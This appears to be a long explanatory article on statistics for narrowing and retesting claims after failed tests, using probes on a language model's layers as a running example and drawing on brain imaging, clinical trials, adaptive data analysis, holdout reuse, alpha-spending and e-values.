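In a narrowing series, the team tests the next claim after the previous one fails, so three rounds on fresh data reach an error rate of 14.3%. The team could still test from broad to narrow and keep the 5% guarantee if it registered the sequence "all 32 layers, then layers 13 to 20, then layer 17" and stopped at the first failure. With a signal at only one layer, though, it would probably stop at the first test.

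Starting at the most plausible layer and widening avoids this. Some wider claims need no test, such as "at least one of layers 13 to 20 carries the signal", which follows from a pass at layer 17. A more useful sequence adds one layer at a time to the claim that every layer tested so far carries the signal. Suppose the order is 17, 16, 18, 15, 19 and so on, and the first four p-values are 0.004, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.09. The team stops when layer 15 fails and claims that layers 16, 17 and 18 all carry the signal. None of those three layers would have been significant under Holm's method on 32 layers.

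The danger lies in starting from the wrong place. If the signal is only at layer 21, the team will most likely fail at layer 17 and can never claim layer 21, even with overwhelming data. (In terms of closed testing, the local test for each set looks only at whichever of its layers comes first in the order, so the global test is simply the test of layer 17.)

The order must also come from a source other than the data being tested, such as a theory of where the model retrieves facts or results from a similar model. If the team ranks the layers on the same 1,000 statements, the first layer it tests is the best of 32 and the guarantee no longer holds. But the team can take the order from the plot of a failed first round and run the sequence on new statements. This uses the plot better than a single claim about layer 17 would, because each test that passes lets the team extend its claim without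 lowering the cut-off.

### How much of a band is active

Brain imaging has the same problem on a larger scale. Researchers divide a scan into around 200,000 small cubes called voxels and look for clusters, connected groups of voxels that all respond strongly to a task. Goeman, Górecki and colleagues explain in *Cluster extent inference revisited* (2022) that a significant cluster shows only that at least one of its voxels is active. A large cluster is therefore a weaker finding than a small one, although it looks more impressive. Neuroimagers call this the spatial specificity paradox.

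Goeman and colleagues illustrate this with scans of 80 people doing a memory task. The standard analysis found six significant clusters, ranging from 100 voxels (p = 0.027) to 8,870 voxels (p < 0.001). Only the smallest cluster located activity precisely. Testing smaller regions inside the largest cluster on the same scans ("drilling down") would be invalid because it uses the data twice, as Andreella, Hemerik and colleagues (2020) point out in *Permutation-based true discovery proportions for fMRI cluster analysis*.

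A claim that there is a signal somewhere in layers 13 to 20 has the same weakness. A more useful quantity is the band's true discovery proportion, the share of its layers that carry the signal. All-resolutions inference, which Rosenblatt and colleagues proposed for brain scans in 2018, gives a lower bound on this share for every possible region, and with at least 95% probability all of the bounds are correct together. A researcher can therefore choose any region after looking at the data and still rely on its bound.

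The bounds come from closed testing. Suppose it can't rule out that some set of three of the band's eight layers is entirely empty, but does rule this out for every set of four. Then at most three layers are empty, so at least five carry the signal.

All-resolutions inference uses a local test due to Simes. For a set of k layers, it rejects the null if the smallest p-value is at most 0.05/k, or the second smallest is at most 2 × 0.05/k, or the third smallest is at most 3 × 0.05/k, and so on. Several fairly small p-values can therefore pass together when none of them would pass alone. Let h be the size of the largest set of layers that this test fails to reject. Chen, Goeman and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Cluster Thresholding with Spatial Activation Guarantees Using All-resolutions Inference*, give the minimum number of active members in a region S as

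d(S) = max over j of [(number of p-values in S that are at most 0.05j/h) − j + 1],

where j runs from 1 to the number of members in S. Dividing d(S) by that number gives the bound on the proportion.

To apply this to layers, suppose the band has the following p-values and the other 24 layers are all above 0.05.

| Layer | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
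| p-value | 0.20 | 0.003 | 0.0025 | 0.002 | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.03 |

Here h is 27. With j = 1 the cut-off is 0.05/27 = 0.00185, which only layer 17 meets, so the formula gives 1. With j = 2 the cut-off doubles to 0.0037. Six layers meet it, and the formula gives 6 − 2 + 1 = 5. Higher values of j give less than that, so at least 5 of the 8 layers carry the signal. Holm's method would have accepted layer 17 and nothing else. The team can now read off the bound for any region it likes:

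| Region | Layers with a signal | Share of the region |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 layers | At least 5 | 16% |
| Layers 13 to 20 | At least 5 | 63% |
| Layers 14 to 19 | At least 5 | 83% |
| Layers 16 to 18 | At least 2 | 67% |
| Layer 17 | 1 | 100% |

Narrowing the claim from 32 layers to layers 14 to 19 is legitimate here, even though the team did it after seeing the results, and it raises the guaranteed share from 16% to 83%. The bound doesn't identify which five layers are guaranteed, so any of the six except layer 17 could still be the empty one.

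Chen and colleagues report the same kind of narrowing in real scans. In 34 people who had to press a button for some faces and hold back for others, the standard analysis found a cluster of 1,835 voxels in the right frontal pole, at the front of the brain. At least 847 of them (46%) were active. Trimming the cluster to its 1,210 strongest voxels left the bound at 847, or 70% of the smaller cluster. In a cluster of 421 voxels in the left insula, at least 25 (6%) were active, and no part of the cluster reached 70%. Both clusters were significant in the ordinary sense, but their p-values would not have shown how different they were.

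If the Simes test can't reject the global null, every bound is zero, so all-resolutions inference is still subject to the block described above. It also covers only the tests the team enters, so a team that tried three kinds of probe at each layer and kept the best one has to enter 96 p-values instead of 32. The Simes test also requires the layers to be independent or positively related in a certain way. This is plausible for neighbouring layers, but Andreella and colleagues warn that the method becomes too conservative when the relationship is strong.

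### Repeating the whole search on shuffled labels

Permutation tests account for correlation by measuring its effect. The team shuffles the "true" and "false" labels among its 1,000 statements, so that any link between the labels and the activations is accidental. It then retrains the probes at all 32 layers and records the highest accuracy. It does this 999 times to learn how accurate the best layer tends to be by chance. If the highest accuracy with the real labels beats all but 9 of the shuffled results, its p-value is (9 + 1)/1,000 = 0.01.

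Each shuffle repeats the real analysis's selection of a winner, so the record already includes the luck from that selection. It also preserves the correlations between layers, because shuffling changes the labels but not the activations. If layers 16, 17 and 18 tend to get the same statements right, they still do so after shuffling. If the layers are independent, the best one needs about 54.7% accuracy to pass, almost exactly the Bonferroni cut-off. If every pair of layers has a correlation of 0.9, the permutation test requires only about 53.5%. A layer with a true accuracy of 55% would then pass about 82% of the time, compared with 58% under Bonferroni.

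The search can involve more than picking the best layer. If the team chose the best of 25 overlapping bands and then the best layer inside it, it can write both steps as a program and run it on every shuffle. The test is valid even though the team reused its data at each step, as long as the program includes every choice the team would have made. A decision made by eye, such as ignoring a peak because it looked like an artefact, is hard to repeat 999 times.

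A pass by itself rejects only the global null. If the search picks the layer with the highest accuracy, the team can also credit that layer. The best of all 32 layers always scores at least as high as the best of any subset, so the bar for the full set is at least as high as the bar for any subset. A layer that clears the full-set bar therefore clears the bar for every subset that contains it, so it passes under closed testing.

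For other kinds of test, the team needs permutations for each subset. In *Permutation-Based True Discovery Guarantee by Sum Tests*, Vesely, Finos and Goeman (2021) illustrate this with a toy example that has five hypotheses and six versions of the data, the real one and five shuffles. To test the first two hypotheses together, they add the two test statistics. The total is 11 for the real data and 3, 11, 9, 6 and 7 for the shuffles. At an artificially lenient level of 40%, the critical value is the fourth smallest of the six totals, which is 9. The real total is higher, so the test rejects. At the usual 5% level, the team needs at least 20 versions to be able to reject, and Vesely and colleagues find that 200 are generally enough.

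Andreella and colleagues apply the same idea to all-resolutions inference. They recompute every voxel's p-value in each shuffle and replace the Simes cut-offs with the highest curve that the sorted p-values all stay on or above in at least 95% of the shuffles. Correlated data usually allow a higher curve, which gives larger bounds.

All of this assumes that the shuffled data are as likely as the real data if there is no signal. Statements written in pairs, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy", break that assumption unless the team shuffles only within pairs. Shuffling also doesn't protect against confounders. If the true statements tend to be shorter, a probe that detects length will score higher on the real labels than on shuffled ones. The test will then correctly detect a link between activations and labels, but the link will be due to length rather than truth.

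### Trials that plan the narrowing in advance

In medicine, researchers who expect to narrow their claim can run an adaptive enrichment trial. The trial begins with all kinds of patients and, after an interim analysis, may enrol only a subgroup that looks promising. PRAISE and PRAISE-2 could have been the two stages of one such trial. The final analysis uses the patients from both stages. It remains valid because the investigators specify in advance a closed test covering the full population and the subgroup, and a combination test, which is a rule for merging the evidence from the two stages.

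Suppose the interim p-values are 0.20 for all patients and 0.03 for the subgroup. The investigators continue with the subgroup, and its new patients give a p-value of 0.01. To claim that the drug works in the subgroup, closed testing requires them to reject two nulls, that there is no effect in the subgroup and that there is no effect in either population. A common combination test converts each stage's p-value to a z-score, adds the two and divides by √2. For the subgroup null this gives

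(1.88 + 2.33)/√2 = 2.97, or p = 0.0015.

For the null covering both populations, the investigators first apply Bonferroni to the interim results, which turns 0.03 into 0.06:

(1.55 + 2.33)/√2 = 2.74, or p = 0.003.

Both are below 0.025, the usual one-sided significance level for drug trials, so the claim passes. The 0.20 did not prevent this, because the investigators had chosen to test the broader null hypothesis at the interim with Bonferroni rather than the overall average.

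The second-stage p-value comes from new patients and needs no adjustment. The Bonferroni step corrects for using the first-stage data to pick the subgroup. Pooling the subgroup's patients from both stages without this correction would bias the result in the same way as testing layer 17 on old and new statements together.

The team with 32 layers can use this method to keep the statements behind the first plot. Suppose layer 17 has the smallest p-value on that plot, 0.004, and a p-value of 0.06 on 1,000 new statements, which misses the 5% level on its own. For the global null, the Bonferroni correction raises 0.004 to 0.128, and the combination test on the two stages gives p = 0.029. Every smaller set containing layer 17 gives a smaller p-value, so the claim about layer 17 passes at the 5% level.

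Combining the stages can also make a claim harder to confirm. If layer 17's first p-value had been 0.03, the Bonferroni correction would have raised it to 0.96, and the new statements would have needed a p-value of about 0.00002 to compensate. A team that has committed to combining the stages can't later decide to count only the new statements. Using only the new data is safer if the team expects its first plot to be noisy.

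Regulators are still working out common rules for such designs. The main text is a draft guideline, E20, from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and industry. The council endorsed the draft for public consultation on 25 June 2025, and the US Food and Drug Administration published it as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). Eglovitch's *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (2026) covers the council's June 2026 assembly and lists E20 neither among the adopted texts nor among the guidelines making progress. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* gave the dates of the next assembly as 17 and 18 November 2026. Existing regional guidance remains in force until the council agrees a final version.

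The draft defines an adaptive design as one whose possible changes are all in the protocol before the trial starts. This excludes changes that investigators make in response to unexpected interim results, and the team arrived at layer 17 through such a change. A trial that may select a population partway through has to specify every candidate population in advance. The draft leaves open the choice of statistical method, such as closed testing or combination tests, but calls for both control of the false positive rate and an estimate of the effect with little or no bias. A valid p-value is therefore not enough. In the example above, the subgroup's average over both stages would still tend to exaggerate the benefit, because its first-stage results helped get it selected.

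RAPS's *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20* reports an industry response saying that many of the draft guideline's considerations for adaptive trials apply similarly to ordinary confirmatory trials. ACRO, an association of companies that run trials for drug makers, welcomed the guideline and said the lack of an international standard had held adaptive designs back.

The draft also advises sponsors to limit the number and complexity of adaptations in one trial, and warns that replacing a sequence of trials with a single adaptive one can leave them less opportunity to reflect on earlier results. A team that registers a closed test over every layer loses some of that opportunity too. It can choose any set of layers afterwards, but it can't use what it learned from the first plot to write better statements or train a better probe.

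## Reusing the same data across rounds

Closed testing lets a team pick its claim after seeing the results, but only from claims it listed in advance. After seeing the first plot, the team may want to try something it hadn't listed, such as dropping the statements about dates, combining its three best layers into one probe, or training a different kind of probe. Adaptive data analysis, a field that grew out of theoretical computer science, studies what a team can still learn from data it has already examined when it could ask almost any question next.

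### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Dwork and colleagues set out the standard model. A dataset consists of n points drawn independently from some population, and an analyst asks a series of questions about that population. Each question is a rule φ that gives every data point a number between 0 and 1, and the analyst wants the average of φ over the whole population, to within a tolerance τ. The analyst can use the earlier answers in any way when choosing the next question. Probe accuracy fits this model, with φ equal to 1 for a statement that the probe classifies correctly and 0 otherwise.

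Answering each question with its average over the dataset can fail badly if even one question depends on the answers to the others. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) describes a researcher who tests many weak hypotheses and then combines them into a single strong one. The team with 32 layers could do the same. Suppose no layer carries a signal and the layers are independent. The team measures every probe on its 1,000 statements, reverses the answers of each probe that scored below 50%, and takes a majority vote of the 32 probes. The vote will be right about 55.7% of the time on those statements, but only 50% of the time on new ones.

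Luck moves each probe's accuracy only about 1.3 percentage points away from chance level, but the vote combines all 32 of these deviations. This inflates accuracy much more than picking the best layer, which gives 53.3% on average. A Bonferroni correction for 33 tests would set the threshold at about 54.7%, and the vote would usually still pass. The correction fails because it accounts for only 33 fixed tests, while the team used the data to choose the 33rd from billions of possible votes.

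*Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2024) summarises how the worst-case error grows. The error is proportional to √(log k / n) for k questions fixed in advance, and to √(k/n) with just one further round of questions that depend on the answers. The table uses results of this kind to give the sample size needed for a given tolerance, leaving out constants and smaller factors.

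| How the analyst gets answers | Sample needed for k questions |
|---|---|
| Dataset averages, questions fixed in advance | log k |
| Dataset averages, questions depending on earlier answers | k |
| A fresh part of the data for each question | k |
| Dataset averages with random noise added | √k |
| A fresh part of the data for each of r rounds | r × log k |

In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) give √k as the general worst-case penalty for reusing data and show that a benchmark that scores models on many criteria can become unreliable just as fast.

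### Why noise prevents overfitting

Adding noise to an answer can make the analysis more accurate. The explanation comes from differential privacy, a definition that computer scientists developed to protect the people in a database. A randomised procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in a single entry, no outcome is more than e^ε times as likely with one dataset as with the other. If ε is 0.02, for example, replacing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by at most about 2%. A looser version allows a small extra probability, δ, of breaking this limit.

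If the team chooses its next claim through such a procedure, it would be almost as likely to choose the same claim if any one statement in the dataset were replaced with a new one from the same population. So on average, the claim can't fit the old statement much better than the new one. This holds for every statement, so on average the claim can't fit the dataset much better than the population. With ε = 0.02 and no signal, the chosen probe's accuracy on the dataset would average at most 50% × 1.02 = 51%. Dwork and colleagues prove the stronger result that accuracy on the dataset and accuracy on the population are close with high probability, not just on average.

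The method works even if nobody knows which analyses the team would have run on different data. Anything the team does with a private answer is also private, including plotting it, arguing about it and changing its mind. The privacy losses from successive answers add up, so two answers with ε = 0.02 each have a combined ε of at most 0.04.

But the noise has to be large if the dataset is small. In a dataset of 1,000 statements, changing one can move an average by 0.1 percentage points. To hide a change of that size at ε = 0.02, the standard method adds noise that averages 5 points in either direction. That is as large as the advantage over chance of a probe with a true accuracy of 55%. With 100,000 statements, the noise would average 0.05 points and hardly matter. More careful analyses allow less noise, but smaller datasets still need more of it.

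### The reusable holdout

A holdout is a part of the data that researchers set aside to check claims formed on the rest, the training set. Normally they can use it safely only once. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an algorithm called Thresholdout that lets an analyst consult the holdout many times. The analyst can examine the training set freely but can access the holdout only through the algorithm.

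Before it starts, the analyst sets a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B. The algorithm adds random noise to T to get a working threshold. For each question φ, it then does the following:

1. If the budget has run out, it stops answering.
2. It computes the average of φ on the training set and on the holdout.
3. It adds a new piece of noise to the working threshold and checks whether the two averages differ by more than the result.
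4. If they don't, it returns the training average. This costs nothing.
5. If they do, it returns the holdout average plus noise, reduces the budget by one and draws a new working threshold.

Suppose T is 4 percentage points, and noise raises the threshold to 4.3. A probe scores 56% on the training set and 50.5% on the holdout. The difference is 5.5 points, so the algorithm returns the holdout score plus noise, perhaps 50.8%, and takes one unit from the budget. Another probe scores 54% on the training set and 51% on the holdout. The difference is 3 points, so the algorithm returns the training score of 54%.

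When the two averages agree, the returned number comes from the training set, so the analyst learns nothing about the holdout except that the averages agree. The holdout is therefore used up only when the analyst overfits. Without noise in the threshold, a single statement could determine whether the averages counted as different, and an analyst could reconstruct the holdout by asking a long series of borderline questions.

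The second probe's answer of 54% could be several points too high, so Thresholdout doesn't provide a test at the 5% level. A team narrowing its claim could treat the answer as evidence of a signal only if it exceeded 50% by more than the guaranteed tolerance.

### An experiment with no signal

Dwork and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial data. They generated 10,000 data points for training and another 10,000 for the holdout. Each point had 10,000 random numbers as attributes and a label of +1 or −1 chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

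Their simulated analyst measured how strongly each attribute correlated with the label. It kept the attributes whose correlations had the same sign in both the training and holdout sets and were at least one standard deviation from zero in each. It then selected those with the largest training correlations and let them vote on the label, much like the vote among 32 layers. Finally, it measured the vote's accuracy on the same holdout set.

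With 500 attributes and an ordinary holdout, the reported accuracy averaged over 63% across 100 runs. The training set gave a similar figure, so comparing the two would not have revealed the problem. With Thresholdout, the overfitting disappeared, and the reported accuracy was within about 4 points of the true accuracy, an error the threshold allowed. In another version, 20 of the attributes really were related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout, so the algorithm didn't succeed merely by rejecting everything.

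The experiment shows how much bias can result when an analyst uses the same holdout first to select and then to confirm. It is weaker evidence for the guarantee, because Dwork and colleagues used a lower threshold and less noise than their proof requires. They also wrote the analyst's strategy themselves, and another strategy might have produced more bias.

### Whether a few hundred prompts are enough

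The formula in their proof requires a holdout of about 840,000 data points for three questions, a budget of one, a tolerance of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence. A team that splits its data into three parts and uses one for each question can guarantee the same tolerance with about 720 data points in total.

Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, found the same weakness more generally. Even after they tightened the bounds, the noise methods beat simply splitting the data only when both the dataset and the number of questions were large. This is partly because the proofs are loose. The guarantees also have to hold against an analyst who deliberately tries to overfit, which few researchers do.

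In simulations by Rogers and colleagues, Thresholdout answered all 40,000 questions to within 10 percentage points when it had more than 5,000 data points, although the best available bounds gave no useful guarantee at those sample sizes. They therefore proposed a method called Guess and Check. An analyst uses any method to guess an answer and a margin of error, and Guess and Check then tests the guess against holdout data and confirms or corrects it. Every failed guess makes later guesses harder to confirm. The method gave valid margins and beat the simple alternatives from about 2,000 data points upwards, though this was on a task with thousands of questions.

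Few interpretability teams have that many prompts, and a narrowing series has few rounds. If a team split 300 prompts into 150 for training and 150 for the holdout, the two accuracies would differ by more than 4 points about half the time by chance alone, even for a probe fixed in advance. Thresholdout would then use its budget on probes that had not overfit. Raising the threshold to avoid this would hide any signal the team could hope to find. The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent, and 300 prompts built from 10 templates carry less information than 300 independent ones.

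A few hundred prompts are not enough for Thresholdout, and with three rounds there is little reason to use it. Liu and colleagues compared the methods on an analysis much like the team's first two rounds. It had 1,000 questions fixed in advance, followed by one that depended on all the answers. The typical error was 0.050 without protection, 0.040 with Thresholdout, 0.031 with simple added noise and 0.028 with splitting the data. When all 1,000 questions depended on earlier answers, added noise did best, with an error of 0.036 compared with 0.050 for splitting.

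### Splitting the data or hiding the scores

To split its data, the team randomly divides its statements into three parts before the first round and looks at one new part in each round. Each test then uses fresh data and keeps its ordinary error rate, however the team chose its claims. The smaller samples reduce each test's power. With 1,000 statements in all, each round gets about 333, and a probe with a true accuracy of 55% passes a little over half the time, instead of 93% of the time with all 1,000.

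A team that cares only about the final claim can explore freely on one half of the data and test once on the other. If layer 17 has a true accuracy of 55% and the other layers are independent with no signal, splitting finds layer 17 about 41% of the time, because the team has to pick it out using 500 statements and then confirm it on the other 500. A Bonferroni scan of all 32 layers on the full 1,000 statements finds it 58% of the time. Splitting is therefore a poor choice if the team can list its claims in advance, but it is worthwhile if the team wants to be free to redesign the probe or the claim between rounds.

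The Generic Holdout of Nakkiran and Błasiok allows the same freedom with a smaller tradeoff. The team again explores one part of its data freely. It then tests a claim on the holdout and learns only whether the claim passed, not the accuracy, the p-value or a plot by layer. Afterward, it can return to the exploration data, form another claim and test that on the same holdout.

Suppose the team will stop at its first pass. When it writes its third claim, all it has learned from the holdout is that two claims failed. A pass would have ended the series, so there is only one third claim it could have reached from its exploration data. It might as well have written down all three claims before anyone opened the holdout, and an ordinary Bonferroni correction for three tests is enough. In general, if the team makes up to s attempts, stops after k passes and uses a cut-off of p each time, the chance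 of accepting any false claim is at most

s^k × p.

With three attempts, one pass and a target of 5%, the cut-off is 0.017, the same as in any joint correction for three rounds. A holdout of 1,000 statements therefore still has 84% power to detect a true accuracy of 55%. If the team continued until it had two passes, the bound would be 9p and the cut-off would fall to about 0.0056.

The team must not see the accuracy in each round. If it did, it could reach a different third claim for every pair of scores, and the correction would have to cover them all. A team narrowing its claim normally looks at the layer-by-layer results of the test that just failed, which this method hides. To use the method, it would need a separate exploration set for its plots, and a colleague or a program to run the tests and report only one word. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest that journals could run the tests this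 way. A team that wants to publish an effect size also needs another small holdout to estimate it.

Nakkiran and Błasiok present the method as an alternative to preregistration, which they criticise for preventing exploration. But a team can easily use both by registering each claim before sending it to the holdout. They also acknowledge that the mathematics is not new. The paper that introduced Thresholdout includes a similar algorithm, SparseValidate, which answers yes-or-no questions and limits the number of yeses.

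### Test sets opened once

Some researchers avoid the problem by sealing a test set, opening it once and never using it again. Sion (2026) kept to this rule in *Before the Choice* after a test failed. Sion studied whether a language model's activations carry information about the option it is about to reject. The model, Gemma-4-31B-it, read descriptions of small mazes and answered A or B. Sion then tested whether a probe could pick out, from six candidates, a particular state on the path the model had not chosen. Sion generated two sets of 4,800 mazes, used one for development and sealed the other.

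To pass, the probe had to beat four simpler methods on the sealed set. It had already done badly in development, but Sion kept the criterion and ran the test. On 293 pairs of mazes, the probe got both members of a pair right 2.0% of the time. A method that used only features of the text and the model's answer did so 19.5% of the time. Sion closed the hypothesis as not met and declared the test set consumed, so that nobody could use it to choose a better method.

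Sion then went back to the development data and labelled everything found there as exploratory. The probe could not identify even names printed in the prompt. An improved probe got 68.8% of pairs right, but a method that found the state on the *chosen* path and picked the only alternative got 81.8%. The task therefore could not show whether the model represented the rejected path, so Sion dropped an already drafted confirmatory test.

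The next design used new pairs of mazes that ruled out this shortcut. The probe was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing (p = 0.18). Sion calculated that a new test set of about 600 groups of mazes would have about a 35% chance of detecting an effect this small, and decided not to build one. The question changed twice after the failure, but the series contains only one confirmatory test, so readers can take its result at face value.

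Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, got a revised claim to pass after an earlier one failed. The study used Ouro-1.4B, a language model that loops through the same block of layers up to four times and can save computation by stopping early. Pagadala compared two ways of deciding when to stop, a trained probe and the model's own exit gate. The first registered test chose each method's settings to save as many loops as possible while losing at most 1 percentage point of accuracy on development data. To pass, the probe had to save at least 2 percentage points more of the loops than the exit gate. It saved 2.4 points less, and Pagadala stopped that line of work.

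An exploratory analysis of the development data then suggested that the choice of settings had determined the result. Under a stricter rule, which also required an upper confidence limit on the accuracy loss to be within 1 point, the probe did better than the gate. Pagadala registered this as a new claim and tested it once on 8,517 sealed questions, 4,750 of which counted towards the main comparison. The probe saved 5.3 points more than the gate (95% interval 4.9 to 5.7).

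Pagadala carefully narrowed the claim from "the probe saves more" to "the probe saves more under the stricter rule", and tested it without the data that had suggested the change. Judging by the interval, the result is about 25 standard errors from zero, so correcting for the earlier failure would make no difference. Pagadala also applied the original rule to the sealed questions, and the probe again did worse, by 2.2 points, so the earlier failure was real and the new pass depends on the stricter rule. The pass also depends partly on unequal accuracy, since the probe lost 0.39 points of accuracy on average and the gate lost 0.08.

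A program enforced the single use of the test data. Before reading the data, it checked that nobody had altered the protocol or the chosen settings, then created a marker file that it could not overwrite. When Pagadala later restarted the program by mistake, the marker prevented a second run. Sion's seal relied more on procedure, and the paper notes that the seal would not have stopped an administrator.

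Rules like these prevent a team from using the same data to choose a claim and test it, and from moving the pass mark after a failure. They do not limit the number of rounds. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) describes three registered studies of models that predict fluid flow, each with new sealed test sets. In *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), all three registered tests in the first stage failed, and each failure determined the design of the next stage. The protocol forbids lowering thresholds or adding random seeds after seeing the data, but its stated rules set no maximum number of tests. A team that followed these rules, with a new sealed set and a 5% chance of a false pass in each round, would have a 40% chance of at least one false pass in ten rounds.

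## Error budgets and e-values for a series of tests

If a team tests every new claim on fresh data at the 5% level, its chance of at least one false pass rises with each test. A team that sets a maximum of three rounds can divide the 5% equally among them. A team with no maximum can't divide it equally, but it can still keep the chance of a false pass across the whole series to 5% if it lowers the cut-off quickly enough from one test to the next.

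### Dividing 5% over an endless series

One way is to set the cut-off for round k at

0.05 × 6/(π²k²).

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … equals π²/6, so these cut-offs add up to exactly 0.05 over infinitely many rounds. As with a Bonferroni correction, the chance of a false pass anywhere in the series is therefore at most 5%. Statisticians call this alpha-spending, after α, the usual symbol for the error rate. The schedule below assumes 1,000 new statements per round.

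| Round | Cut-off | Correct answers needed | Chance of detecting a true accuracy of 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0304 | 531 | 89% |
| 2 | 0.0076 | 539 | 77% |
| 3 | 0.0034 | 544 | 66% |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 555 | 39% |

The 527 correct answers at layer 17 would not pass in any round. In *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022) reviewed methods for testing hypotheses that arrive one at a time. They point out that under alpha-spending, the chance of detecting a real effect falls towards zero as the series continues.

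This schedule suits a team that expects its first claim to hold. Any other set of cut-offs that adds up to 5% is just as valid, provided the team fixes it before the first round. A team that expects to narrow its claim could allow 0.01 for each of the first two rounds, 0.02 for the third and 0.01 for everything after that. The third round would have an 87% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 55%, instead of 66%, but the broad claims would be less likely to pass.

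### Earning the budget back

Alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine proposed in 2008, lets a team add to its error budget, or "wealth", when a test passes. The team puts an amount φ of that budget at risk on each test. In the version Robertson and colleagues describe, the cut-off for that test is φ/(1 + φ). The team loses φ if the test fails and gains 0.05 if it passes.

Suppose the team starts with an error budget of 0.05 and always spends half of its current budget in each round. Its cut-offs then depend heavily on the results of earlier rounds.

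| Round | Cut-off if every earlier round failed | Cut-off if every earlier round passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0244 | 0.0244 |
| 2 | 0.0123 | 0.0476 |
| 3 | 0.0062 | 0.0698 |

Layer 17's p-value of 0.047 would pass in the third round after two successes and fail after two failures.

Alpha-investing can offer these rewards because it limits a different error rate. A team with many true passes can have a few more false ones without raising the share of its passes that are false. The original method limits only the marginal false discovery rate, which is roughly the expected number of false passes divided by the expected number of passes. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) notes that the method does not generally guarantee control of the ordinary false discovery rate, the expected share of passes that are false, and *SAFFRON* (2018) confirms this.

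Later methods do limit the ordinary false discovery rate when the p-values are independent. LORD++ spreads its starting budget over future tests according to a fixed schedule. After each pass, it adds to the budget and spreads the addition by the same schedule. SAFFRON starts with a smaller budget, but a test uses none of it if the p-value is below a chosen level, usually 0.5, even if the test narrowly fails. ADDIS also ignores very large p-values. Robertson and colleagues compared these methods with alpha-spending on simulated streams of 1,000 hypotheses. Alpha-spending found fewer than 20% of the real effects, however common these were. LORD++ did considerably better unless real effects were very rare, and SAFFRON beat LORD++ when more than about 5% of the hypotheses had a real effect.

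A narrowing series gets none of this benefit. The team tests a narrower claim only because the previous one failed, so its error budget shrinks with each round. The budget grows only when a claim passes, and the first pass ends the series. Alpha-investing then works just like alpha-spending, and the last and narrowest claim is the hardest to pass.

A laboratory could share one error budget across many projects, so that successes in other projects would loosen the cut-off for claims about layer 17. Controlling the false discovery rate allows this because the rate is an average over all the laboratory's claims. But a reader who cares only about layer 17 has little reason to accept weaker evidence just because the laboratory was right about something else.

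### Testing by betting

These methods reduce each round to a pass or a fail, so a result that just misses the cut-off adds nothing to later rounds. SAFFRON's discount for near misses is a partial exception. E-values keep the evidence from each round. An e-value is a non-negative number calculated from the data, with an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) explains it as the payoff from a $1 bet against the null. If the null is true, such bets make no money on average, so a large payoff is evidence against it.

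To compute an e-value for the probe at layer 17, the team could start with $1 and, before each new statement, bet 10% of its money at even odds that the probe will be right. The e-value is the number of dollars it has at the end. A right answer multiplies the money by 1.1 and a wrong one by 0.9. If the probe is guessing, these average 1, so the expected amount stays at $1. If the probe's true accuracy is 55%, the money typically grows to about $150 after 1,000 statements.

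For a test at the 5% level, the e-value has to reach 20. By Markov's inequality, if the average payoff is at most $1, the team can end up with $20 or more in at most one case in 20. If it happened more often, those cases alone would push the average above $1.

Ville's inequality extends this bound to every moment of the series. If the null is true, the chance that the team's money *ever* reaches $20 is at most 5%. To see why, suppose the team stops as soon as it has $20. Stopping can't make a fair game profitable, so its average final amount is still at most $1, which means the chance that it reached $20 is at most 1 in 20. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), Jean Ville called this the theorem of gamblers' ruin. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes it as a version of Markov's inequality that holds at all times at once.

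With ordinary p-values, a team that keeps adding statements and recalculating will eventually get a value below 0.05, even if the probe does no better than chance.

### Deciding to continue after seeing the results

Statisticians have worried about optional stopping since the 1930s. Shafer (2023), in *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis*, traces the term to Joseph Greenwood, who in 1938 was trying to correct for the methods of Joseph Rhine's extrasensory perception laboratory. Rhine stopped testing each subject when that subject's success rate looked significant, and then combined the scores.

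Shafer distinguishes this from optional continuation, in which researchers look at their results and then decide whether to run another experiment, perhaps one nobody had thought of at the start. Narrowing a claim after a failed test is a clear example. Ronald Fisher considered optional continuation the essence of experimental work, which he described as "a series of experiments each of which depends on what has gone before".

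Betting allows optional continuation because each bet only has to be fair given what the team already knows. Suppose the team has turned $1 into $3. It can stop, repeat the test or design a new one for a smaller set of layers. If the new null is true, the next bet returns at most $1 on average for each dollar staked, whichever test the team picks, so the $3 isn't expected to grow. As long as the team tests each new claim on fresh data, it doesn't need to know what it would have done if the first round had ended at $0.50, so its forking paths no longer matter.

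Shafer adds that the team may bet only the money it has left. It can't return to $1 after a bad round, and it has to report what it has at the end, not the most it ever had. Under Ville's inequality, a team that reaches a threshold of $20 fixed in advance still passes if it later loses money. But if it falls from $24 to $12, it has only the $12 as evidence to combine with later results.

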